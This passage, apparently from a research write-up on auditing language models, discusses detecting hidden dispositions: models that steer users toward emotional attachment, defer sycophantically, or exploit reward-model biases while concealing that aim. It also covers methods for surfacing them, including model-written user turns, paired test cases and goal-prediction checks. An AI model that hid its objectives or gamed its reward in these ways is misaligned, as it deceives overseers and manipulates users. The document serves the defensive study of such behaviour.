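Some behaviours build up over a conversation. AuditBench includes a model that becomes steadily more excitable and one that gradually steers users towards emotional attachment. The habits in the introspection adapters' training set mostly show in a single reply. If a harmful tendency depends on something that accumulates during a long task, such as pressure from repeated failures, a question in an empty conversation will not trigger the tendency.

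Reading long transcripts may not reveal a disposition either. Summaries of the excitable model's longer conversations explicitly described its rising enthusiasm, but the investigator still mistook it for flattery. These chats were far shorter than the tasks companies give to autonomous agents, where detecting a disposition is probably harder.

### One goal behind many behaviours

The hardest case for questioning is a model whose separate habits serve one aim. Shenoy and colleagues tested a Llama version of a model built for an earlier auditing exercise. Like the model that added chocolate to recipes, it had learned to exploit a reward model's biases and to hide that aim.

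When asked 100 general questions, this model reported 2 of its 52 biases without the adapter and 16 with it. It had picked up one of the 16 by generalizing, without direct training on it. It never reported that it was trying to score well.

This omission has several possible causes. The adapter had learned to name one behaviour per model, and the questions asked about behaviours and quirks, so nothing prompted it to explain what connected them. The model may also hold the aim in a form that is hard to describe. Either way, an auditor with a list of 16 oddities, mixed with some false ones, would have to infer the aim. People can sometimes do this. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that in the original exercise, three of four human teams found the hidden objective using a range of tools.

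### Which measurement covers each gap

| Disposition | What asking tends to give | Measurement that covers the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Broad trait | The right word, if somebody trained the trait deliberately | The same test requests, put to the model and its original |
| Behaviour under a rare condition | The behaviour, often with an invented condition | Many varied prompts, including user messages written by the model itself |
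| Aggregate bias | A policy statement or a generic guess | Hundreds of paired cases that differ in one feature |
| Conduct over long tasks | Unclear, with little evidence | Complete simulated tasks, judged as wholes |
| Goal behind many behaviours | Some of the behaviours | New situations where the goal predicts an unusual choice |

The best evidence about the conditions that trigger a behaviour comes from having the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model that praises only Anthropic researchers rarely revealed this behaviour in chat. When a helper set it to write user messages, many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on conversations. The result for conversations is surprising because that training computed the loss only on the assistant's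 messages. Perhaps those messages mentioned who the user was. If so, the method may miss conditions that the assistant's messages don't reflect. Auditors who have the original model can look for those by comparing weights, as Khilar did.

The main difficulty in detecting an aggregate bias is the number of samples required. Suppose the shop's model gives refunds to 30% of polite customers and 40% of angry ones. An auditor needs about 350 emails of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Writing every email in both tones and comparing the two decisions would reduce the number and rule out better claims from angry customers as the explanation.

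Longer simulated conversations can reveal dispositions that short ones miss, but they can also lead an investigator to overlook others. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator summaries of 50 such conversations per model. With the summaries, it recognised the habit of deferring to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it found a bias about animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 without them, because it relied on the summaries and did less probing of its own. Auditors would do better to run the two kinds of test separately and pool the findings.

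To find a hidden goal, an auditor can guess it from the habits the model reports, then test a prediction that none of the reports mentions. If the model seems to be seeking a scorer's approval, for example, the auditor can check whether it exploits a known bias of that scorer that it hasn't reported. Exploiting it would suggest a goal, because a model that had only learned 16 unrelated habits would have no reason to show another one. A readout such as the Jacobian lens, which showed "reward" inside a model of this kind, can suggest where to start.
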